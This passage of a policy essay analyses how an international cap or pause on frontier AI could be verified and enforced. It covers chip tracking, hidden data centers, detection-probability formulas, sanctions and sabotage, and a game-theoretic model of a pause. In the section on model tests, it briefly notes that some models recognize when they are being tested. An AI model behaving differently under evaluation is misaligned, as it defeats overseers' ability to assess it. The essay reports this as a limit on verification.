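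Training the dangerous model would have to become about 600,000 times more efficient for sixteen H100s to do it in a month. No known advance comes close. The transformer made training 7.2 times more efficient by the 2024 estimate, and about 77 times at 2017 scale according to Gundlach and colleagues. All the progress from 2012 to 2023 made it 22,000 times more efficient. A single discovery within the current approach is therefore unlikely to be enough, though several years of ordinary progress followed by a large jump might be. Past gains are a weak guide to what a different approach could achieve.

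Secrecy would help only partly. Some critics of Plan A want American and Chinese officials stationed in each other's laboratories, with strict limits on what researchers may publish. That could keep such a method from terrorists and smaller states, but both governments would know it, and each could run it on a few chips that the other could not find. The agreement would last only if each government feared the result too much to use the method even in secret.

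## Detecting a violation and answering it in time

During the detection delay, someone has to notice that something is wrong and confirm it well enough to convince other governments. During the implementation delay, those governments have to decide what to do and then do it.

Most of the research is about detecting violations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) sorts the methods in eight proposals for verifying AI agreements, and its analysis ends at detection. Far less research covers how long governments would take to decide and act, although delay there uses up breakout time just as slow detection does.

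### What inspectors can check

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (July 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues assessed which AI agreements states could verify. Satellites and spies can show roughly what a rival is building, but not what its chips compute, so checking that requires the rival's cooperation. The researchers judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centers compute, but could after five years of serious effort. They judged that states also could not yet verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, but might be able to after the same effort.

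Researchers have designed verification schemes on the assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that inspectors will have to check even military uses of AI without learning secrets. One of these schemes would put purpose-built verification hardware in data centers and add a shared data center, checked by both sides, to process sensitive information privately.

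Other studies cover individual methods in more detail. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten, on Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and on Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026). Scher is also the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement.

| What to check | How | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| New chips | Track each chip from the factory to a monitored site | Feasible now, because so few firms make advanced chips |
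| Known chips | Visit them, or have each chip report its location | Visits could start at once with the owner's consent |
| Large data centers | Satellite images and electricity use | Works down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody hides the site |
| Training runs and other uses of chips | Monitoring hardware, code review, rerunning declared work | Needs substantial research first |
| Money | Watch purchases of chips and equipment | Less than a year |
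| Staff | Interviews, whistleblowers, auditors | Interviews and whistleblower programs are easy to start |

Methods that show what a chip is doing are the least ready. An agreement could start without them if the parties were willing to switch chips off. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that inspectors can cut the power to a whole monitored site and check that it stays off. Better methods would let permitted work continue, which would make a cap cheaper and easier to accept. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary of the scenario, estimates that Plan A's verification technology would take one to two years to develop, compared with five in the Oxford report. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up this work now, before anyone has decided whether to slow AI down. That seems right, since a government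 that started only after signing would have the weakest inspections in the first years of the agreement.

### Finding hidden data centers

Koopmanschap and Barten think that chip tracking and monitoring of known sites can keep working as the limit on compute falls, though at a growing cost. Hidden sites are much harder to find when they are smaller. The evidence on satellite images comes mainly from one program that recognizes data centers. It found every site in its sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power that 10,000 H100-equivalents need, but missed all four smaller ones. There are also far more small sites to check. By one estimate, there are 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

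These results are for sites that nobody is hiding. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government could conceal a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if it tried, although they think the upper end would be difficult. They acknowledge that intelligence agencies may be better at finding sites than public researchers are.

Sales and ownership records help limit how many chips could be missing. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable too, which would leave roughly a million chips, or 5 percent of the total, unaccounted for. That figure is an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, which is probably smaller because most of those chips are probably in ordinary use.

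A site small enough to escape satellite detection would also train AI systems slowly. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need more than three years to overtake the frozen frontier and about 32 years to train a system that automates AI research. But if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a run that starts four years later would need under five months instead of 32 years. The search for hidden sites therefore matters most at the beginning. If inspectors track all new chips, the only hidden ones are those diverted before the agreement took effect, and that stock shrinks as chips wear out.

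### Watching researchers

A cap on research is harder to check because research leaves little physical trace. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, on fewer than eight H100-equivalents. He knows of no method that could find every cluster of that size. But researchers usually need larger experiments to learn whether an idea works at scale, and those are easier to detect.

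Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on research and expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be best at exposing secret projects. Both exist already. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could copy this and add asylum for the informant's family. Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut research effort to 1–10 percent of its former level, a figure he calls speculative.

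He favors automated checks for monitored data centers. Reviewing the code there would also make it hard for a secret team to use a new method on any of the large monitored clusters.

Once AI can do research by itself, a secret project needs chips but hardly any staff, so few people could inform on it. Scher therefore considers unknown data centers the hardest part of the problem, particularly if such AI exists before the agreement does.

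### From suspicion to an accepted finding

A government may be fairly sure that something is wrong long before it can prove it, as with chip smuggling today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents reached China by the end of 2025 in violation of American export controls, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000, less than half of the central estimate. Inspectors under an agreement should do better because they would have rights inside China that American officials now lack, but a large diversion can evidently go unproven for a long time.

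Treaties can speed up confirmation by giving inspectors a right of access. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection of any site in any member state at short notice, and the host may not refuse. No member has ever used this right. Governments may hesitate because a demand reveals what their spies know, and because an inspection that finds nothing is embarrassing.

Tests of AI models give weaker evidence. An unexplained jump in ability suggests that someone has done forbidden work, but nobody can predict precisely how good a model should be, and some models now recognize when they are being tested. Scher thinks such results can justify only an investigation.

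### The chance of finding a violation in time

Suppose the other parties have the same chance of finding a violation in every month that it continues. Write m for the monthly rate of findings, so that the average time to a finding is 1/m months. The chance of a finding within a response window of w months is then

P = 1 − exp(−mw)

If a finding takes six months on average, m is 1/6, and a 90 percent chance of a finding requires a window of 6 × ln(10), or 13.8 months. If the parties then need two months to act, the breakout time must be at least 15.8 months. The IAEA aims for about the same 90 percent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025).

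The table gives the breakout time needed for other levels of assurance, again with two months to act:

| Chance of a timely finding | If a finding takes 6 months on average | If it takes 3 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 6.2 months | 4.1 months |
| 80 percent | 11.7 months | 6.8 months |
| 90 percent | 15.8 months | 8.9 months |
| 95 percent | 20 months | 11 months |
| 99 percent | 29.6 months | 15.8 months |

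The average time to a finding is therefore a poor guide to safety. If a finding takes six months on average and negotiators accept a breakout time of eight months, they will be too late more than a third of the time.

The chance of detecting a violation in time also depends heavily on the end point. The violator with 100,000 hidden chips needs 116 days to overtake its frozen rival. If two months are reserved for a response, that leaves under two months to detect the violation, and the chance of doing so is 26 percent. The same violator needs more than three years to train a system that automates AI research, and the chance of catching it before then is over 99 percent. A government that fears being overtaken and one that fears superintelligence could therefore disagree about whether the same inspections are good enough.

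Adding independent detection methods speeds up detection because their rates add. Two methods that each take a year on average to find a violation will together take six months on average to produce a first finding. Monitoring also deters some violations.

The formula probably overstates the chance of detection over long windows, because it treats every violation as equally easy to find. A project that has stayed hidden for two years is more likely to be one that the available methods can't detect, so a third year of searching is less likely to find it than the first was. If 5 percent of violations are impossible to find, the window for 90 percent assurance rises from 13.8 months to 17.7, and if more than 10 percent are, no window is long enough.

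### What Plan A's forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project has modeled a secret Chinese project under Plan A. The model assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China begins diverting chips, also competently, a year before the deal. Under these assumptions, China would hold between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power, with 80 percent confidence, without giving the Americans unambiguous evidence. The Americans might well suspect the project before they had such evidence. Summaries of the scenario usually say that the search would track 98.5 percent of chips. If one country held all of the remaining 1.5 percent, its share would be slightly above the top of the estimated range.

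In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million. The forecasters' median is 1.5 million, before they allow for the chance that someone discovers the project. In the branch that follows a Chinese project, the project has about 500,000.

Readers have asked why that project would need more than ten years when an open race in the same scenario would reach superintelligence in about one. One of the forecasters attributed the difference to compute. In the open race, about half of the 200 million would be doing AI research, roughly 200 times what the hidden project has. Another reader asked what would stop the hidden project from rediscovering the algorithms that everyone else had agreed not to pursue. Plan A does not fully answer this, although the shortage of chips for experiments should slow such discoveries.

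The forecasters think it very likely that someone would find a project of this size before 2040, and they expect lie detectors and better verification to make them more confident. If "very likely" means 90 percent over ten years and the monthly rate of detection is constant, detection would take more than four years on average, and the chance of it happening in the first year would be only about 20 percent. Detection this slow is acceptable under Plan A because the plan assumes that a breakout would take ten years. If the hidden project needed two years, the same search would have only a 37 percent chance of catching it in time, even with an immediate response.

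The forecasters had different intuitions about covert projects while writing, remain very uncertain, and think that more work could greatly improve the estimate. They also say that covert projects become much more worrying if the deal begins after AI has automated programming.

### Restarting and sanctions

The simplest response to a violation is to resume one's own research. A government can do this without access to the violator's territory and on weaker evidence than it would want before an attack. The implementation delay is short if the country has kept its data centers running and its research teams together, and very long if it has dismantled its chips.

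Restarting AI development makes sense for a government that fears falling behind, but it doesn't stop the violator. If superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it, a second, rushed project makes things worse.

Sanctions hurt the violator directly but work slowly. Cutting off new chips matters to a country that needs more of them, but much less to one that already has enough running to finish in four months. Years of sanctions did not bring Iran back within the limits of the 2015 deal. Sanctions are more useful as a known penalty that a government can weigh before it decides to cheat. The other parties can also lift them if the accusation turns out to be false.

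### Sabotage and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The remaining option is to disable the violator's project. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would do this with or without an agreement. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt a former head of Google, and Wang the founder of the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues start with a state that is about to build AI far stronger than anyone else's. Losing control of that AI would endanger everyone, and keeping control would leave the state's rivals at its mercy, so the rivals have good reason to stop the project first. They also have the means, because nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center against hypersonic missiles. Putting one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and bring the total cost to several hundred billion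 dollars, and spies or hackers could still get in. A state that understands this expects to lose its project, so it doesn't start. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age, and they think it already describes the position of the great powers.

They describe a ladder of possible attacks that starts with espionage and escalates to covert sabotage of training, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities. They think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary.

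The threat of sabotage depends on good intelligence, because a state can't sabotage a project it hasn't found. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly have in mind a huge, conspicuous supercomputer, while Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that spies also watch scientists and read their messages, so a large program could be exposed in other ways. This reply gets weaker as better methods and AI systems that do research make the program smaller.

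It is also unclear when to attack. AI improves gradually, and a rival that waits for certainty may wait too long, especially if AI research by AI has begun to accelerate. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining these thresholds among the "wicked" problems that technology alone won't solve. They want the powers to explain the escalation ladder to each other beforehand and to open their data centers to inspection, so that nobody attacks a site that only serves customers. They suggest that AI systems could eventually do the inspecting and report only whether a site is developing dangerous new models. An agreed cap would help because an undeclared cluster or a training run above 10^24 FLOP is a much clearer reason to act than a general sense that a rival is getting too strong.

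Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable even without interference, which makes covert sabotage hard to notice. This unpredictability is a further weakness of covert sabotage, because the attacker may not know whether it has ruined the run or delayed it by a week.

Finally, an attack on a nuclear power's most valuable project could start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states build data centers far from cities, use cyberattacks before missiles, and make sure both sides understand what would provoke an attack. These steps reduce the danger, but a government that doubts its rival would risk nuclear war over a data center may still go ahead with its project, and that doubt may be justified. A strike could also end inspections, as happened at the bombed sites in Iran.

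"Superintelligence Strategy", which proposes MAIM, rejects a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that a treaty without verification or the threat of force would be toothless. This is an argument for adding both to a cap. The paper also argues that the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Its real disagreement with MIRI is over duration, since it doesn't predict that the standoff will last for decades and MIRI's halt might have to.

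### Agreeing on the response in advance

Agreeing on responses in advance doesn't help anyone notice a violation, but it can shorten confirmation, for instance if the treaty treats a refused inspection as a violation in itself. It can also remove most of the time spent deciding what to do, and shorten the action itself if the parties prepare for it while relations are good. The AI Futures Project takes this preparation furthest with "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side keeps its chips where the other could destroy them.

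In the example with a two-month implementation delay, suppose that governments spend a month and a half deciding and half a month acting. An automatic response removes the time spent deciding, which lowers the breakout time needed for 90 percent assurance from 15.8 months to 14.3. This is a modest gain for a slow breakout, and money spent on finding violations sooner would probably do more good. But if the violator overtakes its rival in 116 days, saving the same month and a half raises the chance of finding the violation in time from 26 percent to 42 percent.

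### What false alarms cost

While governments decide how to respond, they may discover that the alarm was false. If monitoring raises a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, there is a 70 percent chance of at least one over ten years. If a real violation is also under way in one month out of fifty, and monitoring takes six months on average to find it, only about a quarter of all alarms would be genuine. Some signals would do worse, such as Ho and colleagues' test for a sudden acceleration in AI progress, which has a 38 percent rate of false alarms.

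The parties could require two independent methods to agree before they respond. If each method raises a false alarm in one month out of a hundred, both will do so in the same month only about once in 10,000 months. But this requirement also delays the response to real violations. If each method takes six months on average to find a violation, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one has found it within 6.9 months, but it takes 17.8 months to reach a 90 percent chance that both have.

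How much error the parties can tolerate depends on how they respond to an alarm. An unnecessary inspection, or a week's halt at one data center, does little harm. If one side restarts a research program because of a false alarm, the accused side sees a real violation and has every reason to restart as well, and the cap may collapse over a mistake. A mistaken strike could be far worse. The sensible arrangement is to make inspections and short halts automatic and to have people decide on anything that is hard to undo.

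Automatic halts, however, work only on chips that inspectors already monitor. If the violator trained at a hidden site, governments would still have to choose between a restart, sanctions and an attack, probably on incomplete evidence and while the training run continued.

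## A model of a pause in which the time to respond shrinks

Inspections that are fast enough when a pause begins may be too slow two years later, even if both sides keep their promises and neither gets further ahead. Gan shows how this could happen using a mathematical model of a pause between a leading country and a follower. Computing power keeps growing while research is stopped, so a country that starts cheating late in the pause can move faster than one that cheats from the first day. Gan also calculates how long both governments would consider the pause worth the cost of monitoring it, which is almost 19 months in his main example.

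Gan, the only author, posted the paper on November 4, 2026. He derived the algebra with help from AI and checked it himself. The paper seems to have no published replies yet. Its main figures follow from his formulas, so the more serious doubts are about the inputs.

### How the two countries progress

Gan measures capability, F, on a scale where 0 is AI that fully automates coding and 1 is AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly all mental work. The leader's speed on this scale is

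leader's speed = φ(F) × (x·K)^ε

K is the leader's total compute, x is the share it spends on research, and φ(F) is how productive research is when models of capability F help with it. Gan sets ε to one half, so quadrupling the compute spent on research doubles the speed of progress. He assumes φ grows tenfold as F rises from 0 to 1 and compute doubles every six months. A leader at full speed gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, and by the end it is progressing about 28 times as fast as at the start.

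The follower has two sources of progress:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F_B is the follower's capability, so the term in brackets is the capability gap. The same law governs the follower's own research and the leader's, but at the same capability and date the follower's runs at 13 percent of the leader's full speed. The rest of the follower's progress comes from the leader, which Gan calls diffusion, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* lists ways Chinese companies benefit from American work. They can train on the answers of American models, buy good datasets cheaply a few months late, read blog posts about promising methods, or steal secrets. In Gan's main example, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress when the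 pause begins.

### Why catching up takes longer than the lead suggests

Suppose the leader halts and, to keep the algebra simple, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount a each month. The gap G then shrinks at a rate of a + δG. If it starts at G₀, after t months it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which gives the catch-up time

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

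The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment of the halt.

The raw lead is the time the follower would need to cover the gap at its initial speed, G₀ / (a + δG₀). Catch-up takes longer than this because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer. Dividing one time by the other gives

T* / raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u

If the raw lead is six months and catch-up takes twelve, the ratio is 2 and u is about 3.9. The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs another six for the remaining 31 percent. It must make about two thirds of that remaining progress through its own research.

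After the leader restarts, it needs little research to stay ahead. It only has to match the follower's own research, because diffusion stops when the gap is zero. In the main example, the leader could do this by using about 0.9 percent of its compute for research instead of the usual 50 percent, though it would then have almost no lead.

The six-month lead and the twelve-month catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. These figures are judgments from a proposal put together in about a week, and Gan's results are sensitive to them. If catching up takes twelve months, a four-month lead implies that diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead implies 58 percent.

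### Why the window shrinks while the gap stays the same

In Gan's mutual pause, both countries stop improving their models but continue safety research and keep adding compute. The capability gap therefore stays fixed, but compute quadruples in the first year, so a secret project that starts in month 12 does research twice as fast as one that started on the first day. By month 24, compute has grown sixteenfold, and a project that starts then does research four times as fast.

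As a result, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 in month 12 and 5.74 in month 24. The follower's own research gets four times as fast over the two years, but the catch-up time falls by only about half because diffusion doesn't depend on how much compute the follower has.

An inspection standard that suits the beginning of the pause can therefore fail later. Suppose the parties promise to find any violation within a year, and the follower starts cheating in month 12. If inspectors find the project ten months later, they have met the standard, but the follower overtook the leader more than a month before they found it. The parties could not foresee this problem from the size of the capability gap.

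The speed of takeoff hardly affects the result. Catch-up time still falls to 5.80 months after two years when Gan doubles the length of a full-speed takeoff to 36 months and keeps the starting lead and starting catch-up time the same.

Critics and supporters of Plan A have discussed a similar danger without a formal model. They use "dry tinder" to mean compute that accumulates during a slowdown and could fuel a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that how much this matters depends on how dangerous AI development would have been without a deal. If extinction was already 99 percent likely, a faster takeoff can add little risk. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented an explosive takeoff and kept the risk at 10 percent, the accumulated chips could end that shortage and raise the risk. This debate is mostly about open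 collapse. In Gan's model, the same chips also make secret cheating faster, even if the agreement holds.

### What each government stands to gain

Gan then adds a game with one round of decisions. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring, and then each decides whether to pause or secretly advance.

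Each government values survival at 1 and full strategic control at another 4, and a race gives each country half the control. A catastrophe would destroy all of this value. Its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. Before the cost of monitoring, each government's payoffs are:

| Outcome for a government | Calculation | Payoff |
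|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Without monitoring, each government does better by advancing, whatever the other does, yet both prefer a mutual pause to a race.

Monitoring changes this by giving the cheat a chance of being caught. With m findings per month and a response window of w months, the chance of catching the cheat in time is again 1 − e^(−mw). If the other government catches it, that government restarts and both end up in the race, worth 1.0. Otherwise the cheat gets 3.2. Cheating does not pay if

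e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0 ≤ 2.5

Using C for the payoff from cooperation, T for breakout and R for the race, this becomes

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(T − R) / (C − R)] = ln(2.2 / 1.5) ≈ 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But governments will pay only so much for it. If each unit of monitoring costs η, a government prefers the pause to the race only if

m ≤ (C − R) / η

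Gan sets η to 27, so the limit is 1.5/27, or about 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

The table assumes that the leader can restart as soon as it finds a violation, so the follower's catch-up time is the whole window:

| Month of the pause | Response window | Findings needed per month | Value of the pause after monitoring |
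|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window shrinks to 6.89 months in month 18.9. After that, the pause is worth less to each government than the 1.0 it expects from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating in month 24, but neither government would be willing to pay for enough inspections.

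The agreement might fail even before month 18.9. If each government expects the other to cheat, both will still race, and the model doesn't rule this out. Gan also solves the model for only one round. Governments that expect to keep renewing the agreement would have more to lose by cheating, which could help it last. He also leaves out false alarms, which could make the agreement harder to sustain.

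The date also depends on values that Gan chose. He acknowledges that his figures for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the other national values are illustrative. If strategic control were worth 8 instead of 4 to both governments, his formulas would give a critical window of 8.9 months, which the follower's window reaches around month 11. The figure of 18.9 months is therefore not a forecast of how long a real agreement would last.

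### Deterring a breakout and preventing one

In the main example, even a low rate of detection deters cheating. At the start of the pause, inspectors need only one detection every 31 months on average, which gives them a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat before it overtakes the leader. That chance is enough because a successful breakout would leave the cheat only 0.7 better off than cooperating, while getting caught would leave it 2.2 worse off than succeeding.

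However, if a government attempted a breakout anyway, it would succeed 68 percent of the time. Gan therefore separates deterring a breakout from limiting its chance of success. To keep that chance below β, the parties need

m ≥ ln(1/β) / w

With a twelve-month window, holding a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent requires monitoring that yields 0.19 findings a month, six times the rate needed for deterrence. This would cost each government 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating. The most monitoring that both would pay for gives only a 49 percent chance of catching a cheat in time. For both to accept the cost of a 90 percent chance, monitoring would have to cost less than 30 percent of Gan's figure, and even then they could afford it only at the start of the pause.

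A deterrence standard may be good enough for a government whose rival weighs costs and benefits much as the model assumes, but it is much too weak for anyone who thinks one successful breakout could end in extinction. Deterrence could fail if a rival values control more than expected, underestimates the danger of its own AI, or believes that nobody will catch it.

A successful breakout in Gan's game might not be decisive, though, because the leader can still finish first after being overtaken. If the only prize goes to whoever finishes first, this follower could not win it by breaking out, and the pause might be much more stable than one would infer from the 18.9-month figure.

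### When the threat to restart is credible

Monitoring deters the follower only if it believes that the leader would restart after finding a violation. For the leader, restarting is better than waiting if

(1 − p₂) × χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁) × Y

Here p₁ is the chance of catastrophe when one country advances and p₂ the chance when both do, χ is the leader's share of control in a race, Z is the value of control, Y is the value of survival, and c and d are the costs of advancing and pausing. The left side is the control the leader recovers by restarting, multiplied by the chance of surviving the race, which is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 in the main example. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra danger to survival, which is 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8. Because the left side is larger, the leader would restart.

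But these payoffs assume that a race has a 40 percent chance of catastrophe, and Gan's own simulation puts it at 80 percent. At 80 percent the left side falls to 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 cost of development alone. The leader would then rather keep waiting even after catching the follower, so no amount of monitoring could deter a follower that knew this.

Safety research during the pause makes a later race less dangerous, so the threat to restart eventually becomes credible. At the simulation's risk levels, this happens after 6.1 months, and the threat can then sustain the pause until month 10.4. Something other than fear of a restart would have to hold the agreement together for the first six months.

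Lower risk does not necessarily help sustain the pause. If Gan sets the risk of a full-speed takeoff to 25 percent instead of the 75 percent he takes from AI Futures Project, a race has a 28 percent chance of catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible from the first day, but avoiding a race is worth less. At the usual cost of monitoring, both governments would support the pause only until month 0.1. At half that cost, they would support it until month 5.3.

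A credible restart is necessary partly because, in Gan's model, the other government can only restart or wait after a finding. It cannot impose sanctions, shut down monitored chips or sabotage the project. A government that is afraid to race might still be willing to take one of these steps, and preparing them would be especially important early in a pause.

The simulated risks also depend heavily on what happens after one country finishes. A mutual pause of 24 months leaves a 7 percent chance of catastrophe if the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending against its AI. If the follower's takeoff continues, the chance is 79 percent. Part of this difference comes from Gan's assumption that the follower learns about safety at only half the leader's full-speed rate. A pause may therefore be much less valuable than his main figures suggest if the leader cannot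 protect everyone from the follower's AI.

### What lengthens or shortens the pause

These variations keep the main example's payoffs except where the table specifies a change:

| Change | Last month in which both would support the pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| A response takes one month | 14.8 |
| A response takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
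| Monitoring costs half as much and a response takes two months | 25.4 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |

A one-month implementation delay shortens the supportable pause by about four months. Cheaper monitoring lengthens it the most. At half the usual monitoring cost, the game stops applying in month 31.8, when too little of the 36-month pause remains for a cheating government to catch up. At double the cost, neither government would pay for enough monitoring even on the first day.

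The last row shows the effect of a verified commitment by the follower to do as much safety research as the leader. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe with a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent, a cut of about 32 percent. Gan applies the same proportional cut to the 10 percent risk in his game, which raises the payoff from cooperation to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The follower could still break out just as quickly but would have less reason to, and both governments would be willing to pay more for monitoring.

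The parties would also have to verify the safety research. The longer pause remains worthwhile as long as this extra verification raises the cost of monitoring by less than 27 percent. That looks achievable if the same inspectors can verify both the pause and the research. But Gan applies a simulated percentage to a risk that he chose, so the extra six and a half months illustrate the effect rather than estimate its size.

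Governments could also slow the follower directly. Halving the diffusion rate raises the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. Plan A recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement. AI Futures Project argues that this makes verification easier and discourages companies from research whose benefits their rivals would share. But publishing research would also speed up diffusion, which in Gan's model gives inspectors less time.

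### Rivals that are closer together

A follower that does more of its own research catches up faster, because this research does not fade as the gap closes, and it speeds up as compute grows. In the following table, the follower always starts six months behind:

| Follower's own research, compared with the leader's | Initial catch-up time | Last month of support |
|---|---|---|
| 13 percent | 12 months | 18.9 |
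| 27 percent | 9.1 months | 8.0 |
| 42 percent | 7.6 months | 2.5 |
| 100 percent | 4.4 months | Never |

China may be closer to the second row than to the first. The follower in Gan's main example does its own research as if it had 1.7 percent of the leader's compute, or about a sixtieth. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the top American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. By Gan's square-root rule, a follower with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can do research at 25 percent of the leader's speed, so the pause would probably lose support around month 8 or 9. ChinaTalk estimates that China is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States. This suggests that diffusion matters a great deal, but it doesn't directly test Gan's estimate that diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's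 progress.

For two countries with equal capability and compute, the window is the time a cheat needs to build a decisive lead, which Gan defines as the progress a full-speed project makes in its first Δ months. If the cheat starts in month d of the pause, this takes

τ = (1/γ) × ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) × e^(−γd)]

where γ is the monthly growth in research speed that comes from added compute, about 5.8 percent. For a decisive lead of twelve months, the cheat needs twelve months at the start but only seven after a year.

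| Lead needed to be decisive | Last month in which equals would support the pause |
|---|---|
| 6 months | Never |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

In this example, two equal rivals can never sustain an agreement if a six-month lead is decisive, because the window begins at six months and both governments need 6.89. If monitoring cost half as much, the same formula implies that their agreement would last almost 11 months. Equal rivals therefore need cheap monitoring to begin a pause at all, while a leader and a distant follower can use it to extend one.

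The leader can cheat too. In the main example, Gan fixes the leader's window at twelve months throughout the pause, although the leader's compute also grows. If he lets that window shrink and assumes that a twelve-month head start is decisive, the pause loses support in month 12.4 instead of 18.9. The earlier figure seems better to quote, since a leader's hidden project would benefit from new chips just as a follower's would.

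The balance of power also affects how much each side gains from cooperating. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race, the follower has less to gain from a pause and more to gain from breaking out, so the last date moves earlier, to month 10.8. At 60 percent, it moves to month 2.9. A large lead gives the leader more time to respond, but it may make the follower less willing to accept an agreement that preserves the lead. Gan varies the lead and the shares of control separately, so his model doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

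### Stopping the growth of compute

Gan takes the growth of compute as given, but an agreement could limit it. Rodriguez and Cox, in notes to a podcast about Plan A, describe countries limiting growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute allowances. If compute itself doubled once a year instead of every six months, Gan's equations would give a catch-up time of a little over nine months after two years of the pause, which is still longer than the critical window. If compute stopped growing, catch-up time would remain constant at about 15 months.

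*Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA de vanguardia*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, proposes a similar pause. Factories would stop making AI chips suitable for training and instead make chips designed to run approved models but not practically able to train new frontier models. Governments would gradually retire the older training chips. The article argues that such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

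In Gan's model, retiring training chips would lengthen the response window as the pause went on, but better training methods would shorten it. Gan excludes the second effect by assuming that capability research stops in both countries until someone breaks out. If that research continued, the window could shrink even while the number of training chips was falling.

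## The argument that no cap holds once breakout time nears zero

A response window that keeps shrinking eventually closes. Some people conclude that a cap shared by several powers can only postpone a race, and that the race ends only when one developer gets so far ahead that nobody can challenge it. A government that accepts this has little reason to negotiate a cap and a strong reason to try to win. The argument has six steps:

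1. Whoever passes the danger threshold first gains a decisive lead.
2. As the permitted level of AI and technology in general advance, breakout time tends to zero.
3. Detecting a violation and responding to it always take some minimum time.
4. A party that cannot respond in time will break the cap itself or attack first.
5. So every cap among several parties eventually fails.
6. So only a single developer can end the race.

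If steps 2 and 3 are right, then after some date no response can arrive in time, even if breakout time is still well above zero. The agreement still ends only if somebody decides to cheat or attack, and step 4 is the claim that somebody will.

### Where the argument comes from

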